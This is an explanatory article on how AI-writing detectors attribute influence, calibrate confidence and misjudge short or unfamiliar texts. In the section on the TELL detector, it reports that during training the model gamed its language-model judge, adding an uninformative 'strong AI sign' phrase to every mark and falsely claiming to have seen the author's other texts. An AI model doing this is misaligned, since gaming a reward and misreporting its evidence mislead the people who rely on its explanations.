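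In May 2023, Turnitin examined the sentences its detector had wrongly labelled as AI and found that 54% were right next to actual AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). The company put the sentence-level false positive rate at around 4%. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, advised teachers to treat highlighted sentences as "areas of interest" and to start a conversation rather than draw a conclusion.

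The 54% means that more than half of the wrongly highlighted sentences came from documents that really contained AI text. A teacher who confronted those students would be wrong about the sentence but right that they had used AI. The remaining 46% includes every false highlight in essays that students wrote entirely themselves, and these errors are likely to do the most harm. The 54% is easy to misread as the chance that a highlight next to AI text is wrong, but calculating that chance would also require the number of correct highlights in the same position.

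The 54% figure is also old and may no longer hold. In the same month, Turnitin changed how it handles the first and last few sentences of a document, where generic introductions and conclusions had been causing false positives, and made the boundaries between its segments more precise. It also designed its October 2026 model for English to be more accurate where text changes between human and AI. Turnitin still warns that in a longer mixed document it can be difficult to tell exactly where the AI writing begins. With any detector that labels sentences in context, the highlighting is more reliable in the middle of a long block than at its edges.

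### How software estimates influence

Influence highlights come from attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of an input moved the classifier's score. The simplest works like this:

1. Score the whole text.
2. Remove one sentence, or replace it with a blank marker.
3. Score what remains.
4. Record the change, put the sentence back, and repeat with the next one.

In symbols, if *f* is the score, the influence of sentence *i* is *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without *i*).

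Measuring each sentence's influence by removing it alone goes wrong when two sentences give the detector the same evidence. Suppose a text scores 0.95 and contains two sentences full of stock AI phrasing. Removing either one lowers the score to 0.94, but removing both lowers it to 0.30. Each has a measured influence of 0.01, so the display would colour neither, although together they account for 0.65 of the score.

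Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging over every order in which the sentences could join the text:

influence of *i* = average over all orders of [*f*(sentences before *i*, plus *i*) − *f*(sentences before *i*)].

In the example, A raises the score by 0.64 if it joins before B and by 0.01 if it joins after, which averages to 0.325. B also averages 0.325, so the two add up to the full 0.65. A text of 20 sentences has more than a million possible combinations, so software such as SHAP approximates the averages. LIME, another popular tool, scores many copies of the text with random words masked, fits a simple weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as the influences. GPTZero describes its values as each sentence's average contribution and says that models as large as its own make approximation necessary.

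Gradient methods look inside the detector instead of removing text. A detector turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how steeply the score would rise or fall if those numbers changed slightly. That can mislead when the score is already close to 1, because the curve is flat there and even the words that raised it get a gradient near zero. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a blank text and moving toward the real one in small steps. If *x* is the numbers for the real text and *b* the numbers for the blank one, then

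influence of *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × average gradient for *i* on the way from *b* to *x*.

Whatever the method, some parts of a text normally push the result toward AI and others toward human. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (Rehman and Islam, 2026) describes a detector that gives each word a score from −1 (toward human) to +1 (toward AI). In the paper's AI-written example, "demonstrates" gets +0.14 and "conclusion" +0.12, but three of the six words listed lean toward human. In the human-written example, "researchers" and "anomaly" lean slightly toward AI. A student who finds a few yellow words in her own essay has no reason to worry about them, although the display might well make her think she does.

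### Highlights that look right but aren't

An explanation can convince a reader without describing what the detector did. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses the standard distinction between plausible explanations, which look reasonable to a person, and faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. Plausible but unfaithful highlights are a particular problem for detectors because AI writing has well-known clichés. A highlight on "Moreover" seems right to most teachers, so few would think to check whether the detector relied on it.

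Two common checks test whether the highlights mark the words the detector relied on. The first masks the highlighted words and scores the text again. If an essay's score falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the highlights cover much of what the detector relied on, but if it only falls to 0.93, the detector didn't need them. The second masks everything except the highlighted words to see whether the score stays high.

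*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reports the first systematic tests of this kind on text detectors. The tests used 305 short answers by people or ChatGPT, three detectors, and three attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and Anchor, which produces if-then rules about the words in a text. In one test, the researchers mixed sentences from human and ChatGPT answers into new texts and had the detector label each text. If the label was "AI", the most influential word should have come from a ChatGPT sentence, and if it was "human", from a human one. SHAP's top word passed 69% of the time and Anchor's words 59%. LIME's top word passed 55% of the time, no better than a word chosen at random (57%). The test assumes that detectors rely on the right sentences, so a poor detector could make a faithful method look bad.

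They also masked the ten words that each method ranked highest, in texts that the detectors had originally labelled correctly. Accuracy fell by 50.4 percentage points when they masked SHAP's words and by 51.2 when they masked ten random words. The texts were only 50 to 150 words long, so removing any ten words probably does enough damage to change the verdict. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that missing words may themselves be a cue for telling human from AI writing, and they found that swapping in random words made a text look more human to the detectors. This is a problem for SHAP and LIME in general, since both work by masking, and a word can seem influential because the detector reacted to the gap it left.

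The methods also differed in how repeatable they were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, repeated runs on the same text agreed at 0.14 for LIME and 0.16 for Anchor. SHAP averaged 0.70 and gave identical results on the two detectors that have no randomness of their own. A teacher who ran a LIME-based display twice could see different words highlighted under the same verdict. Participants in a small user study still rated LIME the most useful of the three. The detectors were all from 2023 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about the attribution methods than about current commercial products.

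Attribution can show what a detector has learned, though teachers never see it used this way. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely used explanations to test whether detectors pick up authorship or only the style of a particular collection of texts. Rehman and Islam's detector shows why they should. It was 97.5% accurate on its test set, and they take its most influential words as evidence that it learned meaningful differences in language. These words include "system" and "background", which fit that interpretation, but also "White" and "Lemay". "Lemay" is almost certainly a name, which is a clue to a text's topic but not to whether AI wrote it. The detector also reads only the first 256 tokens, roughly 190 words, so nothing after that can influence its verdict. Rehman and Islam don't test whether masking the influential words changes the verdict,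 and they say that the scores are not proof that AI wrote a document.

Running several attribution methods and trusting them when they agree doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP and two gradient methods with the effect of directly changing features inside a language model. How well the methods agreed with each other didn't predict how well they matched the real effects. The methods could find emotional wording that had been inserted into a text, but not the places where it had been deleted. The experiment didn't involve AI detectors, but the same weakness would matter for them, because if a detector relies on a lack of typos or personal details, there is nothing on the page to colour.

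An accurate explanation of a verdict doesn't make the verdict correct. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector that measures features of a text and uses a language model to explain in writing how those features contributed to the verdict. In 500 test cases, the explanations covered 98.4% of the evidence on average, and automatic checks found none that misstated whether a feature pointed towards AI or human writing. The test measured only whether the explanations matched the detector's evidence, so a student whose essay was wrongly flagged could still get an accurate account of why the detector flagged it.

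### TELL: a detector that writes out its reasons

Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, trained a detector called TELL to explain its highlights. It copies out the text, marks words and phrases, and gives each one a label, a score and a short explanation, then ends with a verdict on the whole document. In one example, an AI-written passage places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and calls the supermarket Aldi French. TELL marked "Aldi" as AI with a score of 0.88, with the explanation that the company is German and the mistake is very basic, and marked the closing "isn't it?" as weakly human.

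TELL started as GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, and first learned the format from examples, most of them written by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was given a human text and an AI-edited version of it, and was told which was which. It was instructed to explain the giveaways in one of them as though it had never seen the other, and to make 20–40% of its marks point toward the wrong author so that the result would look balanced. The examples therefore taught TELL to justify an answer that GPT-5.5 had been given in advance.

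After this stage, the model could barely detect AI text. The rest of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several annotated versions of a text and was trained to produce more like those that earned higher rewards. The reward depended on whether the labels matched the true author and on how credible another language model, Grok-4.1-Fast, rated the explanations. For some attempts, Creo and Ranganath gave the model the correct answer in advance.

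The same process produced the score on each mark, rewarding TELL more when its score was closer to the judge's credibility rating. A score of 0.88 on "Aldi" is therefore roughly how convincing a language model would find TELL's reason for marking the word. Most readers would mistake it for the probability that AI wrote the word.

On 5,000 test documents, half of them AI-written, TELL had an AUROC of 0.927, which means it gave a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text about 93% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less useful for predicting what a user will see. MAGE, an open-source detector, had an AUROC of 0.913, not significantly lower. But with each threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, TELL caught 63.8% of the AI texts and MAGE caught 4.2%. Creo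 and Ranganath didn't include closed commercial detectors in the comparison.

The evaluation of TELL's explanations used 200 documents on which five human experts had each already commented. Five language models ranked TELL's explanation of each document against the five human comments without knowing which was which, judging whether they were specific, checkable, coherent, plausible and consistent with the real world. If TELL came second out of six, it had beaten four of the five experts, for a win rate of 80% on that document. The average win rate over all documents and judges was 72.3%, where 50% would mean that TELL was no better than the experts. Average win rates from individual judges ranged from 66% to 78%.

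This number warrants caution. The judges didn't know who had written each document, so a persuasive case for the wrong author could win. In the example that Creo and Ranganath print, the judges ranked overall comments on the document, not the explanations attached to single words. A language model had also rewritten the human comments in TELL's style, so that the judges wouldn't prefer comments just for their polish, and in the same example it reversed one expert's point. The expert had argued that the text uses "don't agree" where AI would have written "disagree". In the rewritten comment, the expert instead claims that the text avoids "don't agree", which any judge could check and find false.

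During training, a language model also judged TELL's explanations, and TELL learned to exploit this. It began adding a phrase about "a very common strong AI sign" to every AI mark, which raised its reward but gave the reader no information. It also falsely claimed to have seen the author's punctuation habits in other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the judge's instructions to stop this.

Unlike a percentage, the explanations give a reader something to check. In another example, a text says that 24 students each joined at most one club, but then lists clubs of 15, 12 and 9 members, which makes 36. TELL flagged the contradiction and correctly labelled the text AI, while Pangram rated it 100% human. A teacher can confirm the error in seconds and may feel that this confirms the verdict too. But the error shows only that the text is wrong, since students also make mistakes like that without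 AI.

Creo and Ranganath acknowledge this risk and cite research in which explanations anchored people to a system's answer even when the answer was wrong. They had no budget to test TELL on people, so the 72.3% doesn't show whether teachers would make better decisions with TELL's explanations than with a bare percentage. They also tested only texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, so a cluster of AI marks in one paragraph is no evidence that AI wrote that paragraph and a person wrote the rest.

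## Whether a displayed probability matches how often the detector is right

TELL's score of 0.88 for "Aldi" looked like a probability and wasn't one. GPTZero does present its percentages as probabilities, so anyone with enough documents of known authorship can check them. Collect the documents that got a 79% verdict, count how many of those verdicts were right, and see whether the answer is about 79%. If it is, and the same holds at every other level, the detector is calibrated. Adam gives this as the ideal for GPTZero's scores. In symbols,

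Pr(the verdict is right, given a displayed confidence of *c*) = *c*, for every *c*.

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audits models that pick one option from a list and attach a probability to it. He points out that calibration applies only to groups of predictions. If a detector is calibrated, a teacher who sees a 79% verdict on an essay can expect about 21 of every 100 such verdicts to be wrong, but can't tell from the screen whether this is one of them.

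If AI wrote half the essays in a pile, a detector that shows 50% for every one is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ones AI wrote. A detector can also be accurate but badly calibrated if it always picks the right label but never shows more than 60% confidence, because it is right 100% of the time.

### Measuring the mismatch

A reliability diagram compares a detector's displayed confidence with how often it is right. Researchers sort the detector's results into bins by displayed confidence, then plot one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the proportion of right answers on the vertical. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the detector is overconfident, and points above it mean the detector is right more often than its displayed confidence.

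Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of results in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a detector shows 0.98 for 600 documents and is right on 95% of them, and shows 0.79 for 400 documents and is right on 70%.

| Displayed | Results | Right | Gap | Share of results | Contribution |
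|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| 0.79 | 400 | 280 (70%) | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.036 |
| | | | | **ECE** | **0.054** |

On average, the displayed confidence is 5.4 percentage points too high. The 0.98 group contributes only a third of that, but it is the most worrying group because users are most likely to act on its results. A detector that was right 98% of the time would make 12 errors in the group's 600 results, but this one made 30.

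Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin from 0.7 to 0.9 holds 200 results. The detector shows 0.75 for half of them and is right on 85%, and shows 0.85 for the other half and is right on 75%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every displayed number is off by ten points. When bins hold few results, ECE can be above zero even for a well-calibrated detector, because ten results at 0.79 can be 70% or 80% right but never 79%.

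Brom therefore also reports the Brier score, which needs no bins. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability of AI and the truth (1 for AI, 0 for human), averaged over all texts. A human essay scored 0.98 has a squared difference of 0.96, and one scored 0.79 has a squared difference of 0.62. On average, the score is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, so exaggerated confidence makes it worse.

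Published reliability diagrams for AI-text detectors are scarce, but *SnapJudge* includes some for detectors of AI-written mathematics. The diagrams divide scores into eight ranges and plot the share of AI texts in each, weighting AI and human texts equally. The detector that worked from plain text was overconfident on unfamiliar human writing. The study's own detector was better calibrated on both familiar and outside test sets.

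### Why scores crowd near 0 and 1

When Meta released Llama 4, Pangram ran eleven samples of the model's writing through its detector at the time, which displayed an AI likelihood of 99.9% for each. The detector had computed 100% every time, but Pangram rounds down on screen to signal that it can never be completely sure. This is honest, but readers can't tell from eleven identical numbers which sample came closest to being classified as human.

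Training produces this crowding. The last layer of a two-class network computes a raw number *z*, which can be any size, and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training minimizes a loss, which for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.010 for a correct answer at 0.99 and about 0.001 for one at 0.999. Because some loss always remains, training keeps pushing *z* further from zero even after the network classifies every training text correctly. The scores grow more extreme without the detector getting any better at classifying texts it hasn't seen.

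Scores that crowd near 0 and 1 can still be accurate. A score of 0.999 is right if AI wrote 999 of every 1,000 texts that receive it, and the best detectors may come close to this on ordinary English prose that is all human or all AI. Unusual texts are a problem because they usually score near 0 or 1 too, so a reader can't tell them from ordinary texts by the score.

Temperature scaling is the standard fix, according to Brom, and goes back to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It divides *z* by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting it to a probability. The developer chooses the *T* that works best on labelled texts the network didn't train on. A *T* above 1 pulls every score toward the middle.

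The detector in the table needs a temperature *T* of about 1.4. This turns 0.98 into 0.94 and 0.79 into 0.72, much closer to the true 95% and 70%, and ECE falls from 0.054 to about 0.013. A single *T* can't reduce ECE to zero here, because the first group needs 1.32 and the second 1.56. Brom notes that a single temperature often fails unevenly like this.

Dividing every *z* by the same number leaves the texts in the same order, and a text above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Any other threshold must change to flag the same texts. If an essay's score fell from 0.98 to 0.94, a school that investigates scores above 0.95 would no longer investigate it. With three classes, as in GPTZero, each document keeps its most likely label.

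The developer also has to choose which texts to use for calibration. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a detection contest whose scoring included the Brier score. The team calibrated one of its two models on up to 2,000 texts from each of several collections. AI texts outnumbered human ones, so the team added news articles and forum posts written by people. A different mix would have produced different probabilities from the same raw scores.

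### What GPTZero and Pangram mean by confidence

GPTZero also calibrates its scores after training. Adam says this keeps the detector from being overconfident "for the most part", but that perfect calibration is nearly impossible. Because a score like 79% is hard to interpret on its own, the company adds a confidence word. GPTZero lists the current wording and error rates on a help page updated in October 2026.

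| Confidence word | Error rate | Wrong results per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | under 2% | fewer than 20 |
| Moderately confident | around 10% | about 100 |
| Uncertain | 14% or higher | 140 or more |

Most people wouldn't call a verdict "uncertain" if it were wrong 14% of the time and right 86% of the time. But GPTZero's "uncertain" band has no upper limit on the error rate, so it also covers results that are little better than a guess, and GPTZero advises treating all of them as no clear signal.

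According to Adam's earlier post, the company had tuned "high" confidence, its top level, to an average error rate below 1%. That limit has since doubled, possibly because the detector got worse, the test texts got harder, or the company just chose more cautious wording. A card can now show both "100% AI" and "highly confident" even though the company's limit allows nearly one such verdict in 50 to be wrong, so the 100% can't be literal.

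The table's error rates also combine all kinds of verdicts. Suppose 1,000 highly confident results consist of 500 "AI" and 500 "Human" verdicts, and 15 are wrong, which is within the limit. If all 15 are AI essays labeled "Human", there are no false accusations, but if all 15 are human essays labeled "AI", 3% of the "AI" verdicts are false accusations. GPTZero says its detector generally errs on the side of "human", with low confidence, when it is unsure, so it probably misses AI text more often than it falsely flags human text. This also makes an uncertain "Human" verdict weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

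Adam says GPTZero tuned the cut-off between the words on a varied internal dataset that the model had never seen. A cut-off that only just meets its target on a sample usually does so partly by luck. Brom tested this on models that aren't AI detectors. Cut-offs he chose to meet a promised accuracy on one sample missed it on more data of the same kind in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that builds in a safety margin met it in all 190. Adam doesn't mention such a margin, but he warns that some kinds of document will have a higher error rate than average and advises against punishing anyone over a single scan.

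GPTZero has also changed what its confidence measure means. In the version it introduced in December 2023, high certainty meant that the training data contained texts of similar tone, style and format. A detector can still misjudge a familiar kind of text, and it can be right about an unfamiliar one.

Pangram's rating of High, Medium or Low has no published error rates to compare with GPTZero's. According to the version 4 model card, as quoted by Utomo, the rating "is not a calibrated probability estimate". It measures how sharply the model's probabilities peak on one label. For example, a split of 97% AI, 2% AI-assisted and 1% human is sharply peaked, while one of 40%, 35% and 25% is not. A sharp peak is usually on the correct label, but on unusual text it can be on the wrong one. In its documentation for version 3.1, Pangram called the rating the model's "confidence level for this classification",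 which sounds much more like the chance that the label is right.

If "High" had meant "right 99 times in 100", deBoer should have had trouble finding contradictions in which the detector gave two opposite labels, both with high confidence. He found them easily, though he was looking for them.

A vendor or researcher who describes a detector as "calibrated" may mean only that someone chose its threshold carefully. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) present a detector that estimates whether a document's ideas came from AI, whoever wrote the words. They set aside about 80,000 human documents for "calibration" and used them to find the cut-off that flags 1% of human writing. That cut-off was an AI probability of 86.3%, so a document at 85% is labelled "human". The rule makes sense for avoiding false accusations, but a user who saw "85% AI" next to "Human" would reasonably think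 the software was broken.

### Short texts

Every temperature, threshold and confidence word is set using some collection of texts, and it holds for texts like those. Brom set a threshold in English so that a model's answers above it would be right 95% of the time. The model, which again wasn't an AI detector, sorted short user requests. With the same threshold, its answers reached 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions. Typing errors also brought accuracy below 95%, and a single typo could change an answer that had a probability of 0.9999.

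Short texts are the simplest case to work out. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, analyse detectors whose score is an average over the tokens of a text. As with single sentences, fewer words mean a noisier score, so more human texts land above the threshold by chance. If a threshold flags a chosen share of human texts at *n₀* tokens, the share at *n* tokens is

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n*/*n₀*)),

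where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *x*, and *z* is about 2.33 for a rate of 1%. (This *z* has nothing to do with the one in temperature scaling.) At a quarter of the original length the square root is 0.5, so *z* effectively shrinks to 1.16 and the rate rises from 1% to 12.2%.

In Janga and Zhan's simulation, a flag was less reliable on short texts than on long ones. With a threshold set at 200 tokens, the detector flagged 61% of AI texts and 1.07% of human ones. If half the texts were AI-written, a flag would be right 98% of the time. At 10 tokens, the same threshold flagged 52.5% of AI texts and 29.5% of human ones, so a flag would be right only 64% of the time given the same mix. A display that showed "98%" in both cases would be calibrated for the long texts but far too high for the short ones.

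They then tested real detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, and on AI versions of them written by two small open models. Each threshold was meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. Log-likelihood, the second detector below, measures how probable the wording is according to the language model GPT-2.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged by Binoculars | Human texts flagged by log-likelihood |
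|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Binoculars behaves roughly as the formula predicts. Log-likelihood does the opposite, because short human passages are less predictable to GPT-2, which probably has too little context to guess the next word. This moves their scores away from the AI side, so users of log-likelihood would accuse fewer people but catch hardly any AI text. A user who knows that a threshold came from long essays therefore still can't tell which way it will err on short answers.

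Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5% for every detector and length, but it couldn't make up for the lack of evidence in short texts. With these thresholds, Binoculars detected 10.5% of the AI texts at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to detect 80%. Their system withholds its verdict at lengths where it detects too few AI texts.

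These free detectors do no training of their own, and trained commercial ones can do much better. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy largely held up on passages under 50 words, while the other detectors' results varied by case.

### New genres, languages and AI models

The error rate also depends on the type of text. In Janga and Zhan's test, a single log-likelihood threshold for all 50-token texts gave an overall false positive rate very close to the intended 5%, but the rate was 13.2% for Wikipedia passages and 0.8% for news. A user who trusted the 5% figure would underestimate the risk of a false positive on Wikipedia text and overestimate it on news.

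Rajendhran and colleagues also used one threshold, for eight formats of English web writing, and it held up better on other data. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1% and got an average of 0.6% on outside benchmarks and 0.1% on human documents in 24 languages. One likely reason is that their detector scores an English outline of each document, made by another program, instead of the original wording. The outline leaves out much of what differs between genres and languages. The averages could still hide a high false positive rate in one format, as the 5% figure did.

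New AI models mostly make the "Human" verdict less reliable. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it told users that in recent weeks the detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Nothing on the screen showed this to people who checked such text during those weeks. Even when a detector isn't catching up with new models, its miss rate varies with the AI model that wrote the text. Utomo, citing the model card, says that the last release of version 3.3 missed 2% of English AI texts overall but 5.1% of those by Google's Gemini, and that version 4 cut the Gemini figure to 0.5%. How far to trust "Human" therefore depended partly on which chatbot a student might have used, which a teacher doesn't know.

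Glickenhaus and colleagues claim that version 4 of Pangram's detector handles unfamiliar text better than version 3 did, but its results on languages other than English differ widely between the company's tests and an outside one. In Pangram's own tests, the highest miss rate among the 18 languages Utomo mentions was 5.3%, for Urdu. Visokay and colleagues ran version 4 on a different multilingual benchmark, where it caught 70.8% of the AI text and missed about 29%. The open detector they used caught 36.3%. The two collections must differ in ways that greatly affect the detector, and a Spanish or Urdu speaker who gets a "Human" verdict can't know which one their text resembles.

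How someone sets up a writing task can matter as much as language. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, tested this with 1,882 Russian documents. He gave AI models 45 tasks, each worded in three ways, from a neutral specification to an instruction to avoid the usual marks of machine writing. He compared texts by the same model for the same task, so only the wording of the request differed. Four procedures scored how machine-like each text was: a fixed index of language features, a trained classifier, a measure based on a language model's predictions, and a language model acting as judge. Changing the wording lowered the first three scores and raised the judge's.

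Kirichenko also found that removing emphasis markers from a document left its full text identical but changed which lines the software treated as headings. This alone turned a confident "machine" verdict into "human". Neither a writer nor a teacher who pastes an essay from one program into another can predict such an effect.

His third finding was that knowing only a text's source, without reading it, was enough to separate human from AI texts almost perfectly in his collection. Most collections have some of this problem, since researchers usually take human texts from websites and generate the AI ones themselves. A detector can learn to recognize the source instead of the authorship and then look very well calibrated on held-out texts from the same collection. The reliability diagram would not reveal this, because every point on it comes from those sources.

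### Second-language writers

The best-known worry about unfamiliar writing is that detectors will misjudge people who write in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays by non-native English writers through then-current detectors, which often labelled them as AI. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar constructions.

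The 91 essays are still in use, and the result has reversed, at least for one product. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of them. That's a real improvement, but Masrour and colleagues say in the same document that nobody should trust a published benchmark as a current measure, since developers can easily train on it. By 2026 these essays had been public for three years. The company also tested 600 human academic texts that had gone through Google Translate and flagged one, which is too few errors to show whether translated writing is flagged more often than the rest.

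Janga and Zhan cite a 2026 study that ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents and found false positive rates on human text from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Editing style also confounded the results, because a detector may be reacting to how someone polished a text. It is therefore no longer safe to claim that AI detectors in general are biased against second-language writers, but it isn't safe to claim that the problem is solved either. A school needs to know its own detector's error rate on writing like its students'.

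A detector's probabilities can be well calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group of writers. Suppose a detector shows 98% on 1,000 essays and is right on 980, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If second-language writers wrote 50 of the essays and 10 of the 20 errors are among them, the detector is right on 80% of their essays and about 99% of everyone else's. All 1,000 students still get the same 98% score, and the second-language group is so small that its errors lower the overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

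### Asking a chatbot

People also ask chatbots, instead of detectors, whether a text is AI-written. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was only a few months too early in asking a chatbot.

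In one test, chatbots read 860 documents one at a time and judged who wrote each. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) was right 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. Cheaper models are riskier. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled about 14% of the fully human documents as AI, while Fable 5.2 labelled none of them as AI.

In the prompt, the researchers asked for the share of the prose that AI had produced, from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.5 or more as "AI". An answer of 0.7 meant that AI wrote an estimated 70% of the text, like Pangram's percentage, rather than that the chatbot was 70% confident. The 94% therefore doesn't show whether a chatbot that claims to be 90% sure that AI wrote an essay is right 90% of the time.

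Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the person who had written a text and state its confidence. The stated confidence was far too low. On recent public writing it averaged 17%, but the model named the right author 27% of the time. A quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were correct, which implies that the rest were right only about 7% of the time. The confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones very well, but it was inaccurate as a probability. Someone who took "30% sure" literally would dismiss a name that was very probably right.

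Other models erred toward overconfidence. Of Fable 5.2's answers, 0.3% were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek model also stated the highest confidence on average and named the fewest authors.

Naming one author among millions is a very different task from choosing between "human" and "AI", so Fable 5.2's underconfidence on the first may not carry over to the second. A teacher who asks a chatbot how sure it is that AI wrote an essay will still get a percentage. To interpret it, the teacher would need to know how often that chatbot is right when it gives that percentage for this question, and this may differ greatly between two chatbots that both answer "80%".

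## From an error rate to the chance that a flagged text is AI

Detector makers usually advertise a false positive rate, and people often mistake it for the chance that a flagged text is human. A moderator of a small online community for romance readers does this in Very Fine Print's *Scanning for Pangram errors*. The post gives Pangram's false positive rate as 1 in 10,000 and concludes that a text the detector calls AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. By the same reasoning, a text flagged by a detector with a 1% rate would be 99% likely to be AI.

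The false positive rate means that the detector flags one of every 10,000 texts that people write. The moderator needs the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of flagged texts that people wrote. Both rates start from the number of human texts wrongly flagged, but the false positive rate divides it by all human texts, while the false discovery rate divides it by all flagged texts. Where few people use AI, there are far more human texts than flagged texts, so the false discovery rate is much higher.

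### Deriving the false discovery rate

The false discovery rate depends on three quantities:

- *b*, the base rate, or the proportion of AI texts among everything the detector checks
- *f*, the false positive rate
- *d*, the proportion of AI texts that the detector flags

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a flag, given the author, into the probability of the author, given a flag:

Pr(human, given a flag) = Pr(flag, given human) × Pr(human) ÷ Pr(flag).

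Every flag falls on either a human text or an AI text, so Pr(flag) is (1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*, and

false discovery rate = (1 − *b*)*f* ÷ [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*].

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and catches 85% of AI texts, and AI wrote 5% of the essays at a school. Wrongly flagged human essays make up 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 of all essays, and flagged essays of either kind make up 0.0095 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.052. The false discovery rate is therefore 0.0095 / 0.052, or about 18%, and a flag is right about 82% of the time.

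The same calculation is easier to follow in counts. Each column below is based on 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 85% of the AI-written ones.

| | 5% AI, false positive rate 1% | 30% AI, false positive rate 1% | 5% AI, false positive rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI essays | 500 | 3,000 | 500 |
| AI essays flagged | 425 | 2,550 | 425 |
| Human essays | 9,500 | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| Human essays flagged | 95 | 70 | about 1 |
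| Flags that are right | 425 of 520 (82%) | 2,550 of 2,620 (97%) | 425 of 426 (99.8%) |

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, considers a weaker detector, which catches 95% of AI essays but also flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote half the essays, a flag is right 95% of the time. If AI wrote 1% of them, a flag is right only 16% of the time, because 10,000 essays would produce 95 correct flags and 495 wrong ones.

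A flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by *d* ÷ *f*, which is 85 for the detector with the 1% rate. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 85 to 19, a probability of 82%. Reading "1%" as "99% certain" is correct when AI wrote about 54% of the essays. People who read it that way trust the flag too much when the base rate is lower and slightly too little when it is higher.

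Percentages that a company has carefully calibrated depend on the base rate too. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts need not give the right probabilities in a classroom with a different mix. A displayed 98% means odds of 49 to 1 in the half-and-half collection. If AI wrote 5% of a school's essays, the odds are 19 times lower, about 2.6 to 1, and the same screen ought to show 72%. (This assumes that the school's human and AI essays otherwise resemble the ones in the collection.)

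### When the misreading is harmless

At a base rate of 5%, the detector with the 1 in 10,000 rate has a false discovery rate of about 1 in 450. The moderator's reading of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of 22, but this makes almost no practical difference, because nobody moderating a book forum would treat a 99.8% chance that a flag is right differently from a 99.99% chance. The error would matter only if AI texts were very rare. If one text in every 1,000 were AI, a flag from the same detector would be right about 89% of the time, and if none were, every flag would be wrong.

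The moderator then built a collection meant to contain no AI text, to check that Pangram hadn't just memorised old books during training. This involved cutting the spines off 45 old books that had no digital edition and scanning the pages. Pangram split the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and labelled four of them AI or AI-assisted. The scanning software, itself an AI model, had invented text in all four, including a table in Chinese on a blank page. Pangram therefore flagged no segment that contained only the authors' own words.

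Finding no errors in 8,029 segments is good evidence of a low error rate, but it can't confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. The true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700 and still produce this result about 5% of the time, and because the segments come from only 45 books, they aren't 8,029 independent tests. Even at 1 in 2,700, a flag would be right about 99% of the time if AI wrote 5% of the texts. The Decoder reported that Pangram now claims a lower rate, about 1 in 24,000.

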